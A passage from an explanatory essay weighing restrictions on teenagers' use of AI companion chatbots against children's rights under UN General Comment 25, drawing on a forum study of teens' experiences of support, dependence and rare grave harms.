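The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children rights to expression, information, privacy and play, as well as to protection from harm. In General Comment 25 (2021), the UN committee that monitors the Convention explains how these rights apply online. It says that restrictions on children's expression, including safety filters, should be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that children should be told the reasons for them in language they can understand. It also tells governments to respect children's evolving capacities, which means giving children more say as they become better able to judge for themselves.

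A ban on open-ended chat for everyone under 18 fits this standard poorly because it treats a seven-year-old and a 17-year-old student alike. Such a ban is also hard to call necessary if time limits and a less seductive persona would prevent most of the harm. Limiting a seven-year-old to a menu or a guided story could easily meet the standard.

One reply is that children have no right to a particular company's product. A girl who loses her Character.AI boyfriend can still write stories, search the web and talk to her friends. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child also binds governments rather than companies, and the United States has never ratified it. This is a good answer when one company withdraws one kind of chatbot, but it is less convincing when a government bans a whole category, especially one defined broadly enough to include general assistants.

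The right to privacy also limits alternatives to a ban, such as parental monitoring. General Comment 25 says that monitoring should be proportionate and suit the child's capacities. Letting parents read full transcripts may be reasonable for an eight-year-old, but a 16-year-old who is questioning their sexuality could be in real trouble if a parent read theirs. For older teenagers, alerting parents to serious danger is easier to justify, as long as the teenagers know in advance what will trigger an alert.

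### People with the least support

A restriction does little harm to a teenager who can talk to her mother, two close friends and a school counsellor. It may do much more harm to one of the teenagers Berkane and colleagues paraphrase, who had no family to confide in and described being alone with their thoughts and ChatGPT. Another realized through a conversation with a chatbot that what they had thought was bullying was sexual assault. The researchers warn against using their results to argue for outright restriction, because AI companions can support teenagers who have few other options.

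The same teenagers may also be the most likely to become dependent. One wrote on the forum Berkane and colleagues drew from that they no longer confided in parents or friends, only in ChatGPT, because it was easier. Removing a chatbot hurts a teenager who would otherwise have no one to confide in, but it may greatly help one who is using it instead of approaching people who would have helped. Forum posts can't show which case is more common, and the effect probably differs from one teenager to the next.

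A company doesn't need to settle this question before it acts. It could remove romance and unlimited sessions but keep a plain assistant that will listen when a user has had a bad day. A school or government that wants to remove the assistant too should first make sure isolated teenagers can reach a counsellor, because a helpline poster is a poor replacement for an assistant that answered them every night.

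### Rare, grave harm

The formula for net benefit uses averages, which can hide how harm is distributed. Suppose 100,000 teenagers use an AI companion and the average harm is 10 units, for a total of a million. Each of them might have lost a little sleep, or one might have died while the rest were unharmed. The formula gives the same result in both cases, but many people who would reject a restriction to prevent the lost sleep would accept it to prevent the death.

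A restriction might itself lead to a death, which complicates the argument some would make that no amount of enjoyable role-play can justify even one. Berkane and colleagues describe a user who asked during an outage how they were supposed to hold back thoughts of suicide. Another user had heard from a chatbot that their life was worth living. Neither post proves that a chatbot kept anyone alive, but a company that gives special weight to deaths has to look for those a restriction might cause as well as those it might prevent.

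Trials won't detect rare deaths linked to AI companions. If a companion contributed to one death a year per 100,000 users, a year-long trial with 10,000 teenagers in open-ended chat and 10,000 in restricted mode would most likely have no such deaths in either group. Companies and regulators will instead have to learn from individual cases, as air safety investigators do, by examining the chats and circumstances of each teenager who comes to serious harm, including those who had recently lost access to open-ended chat.
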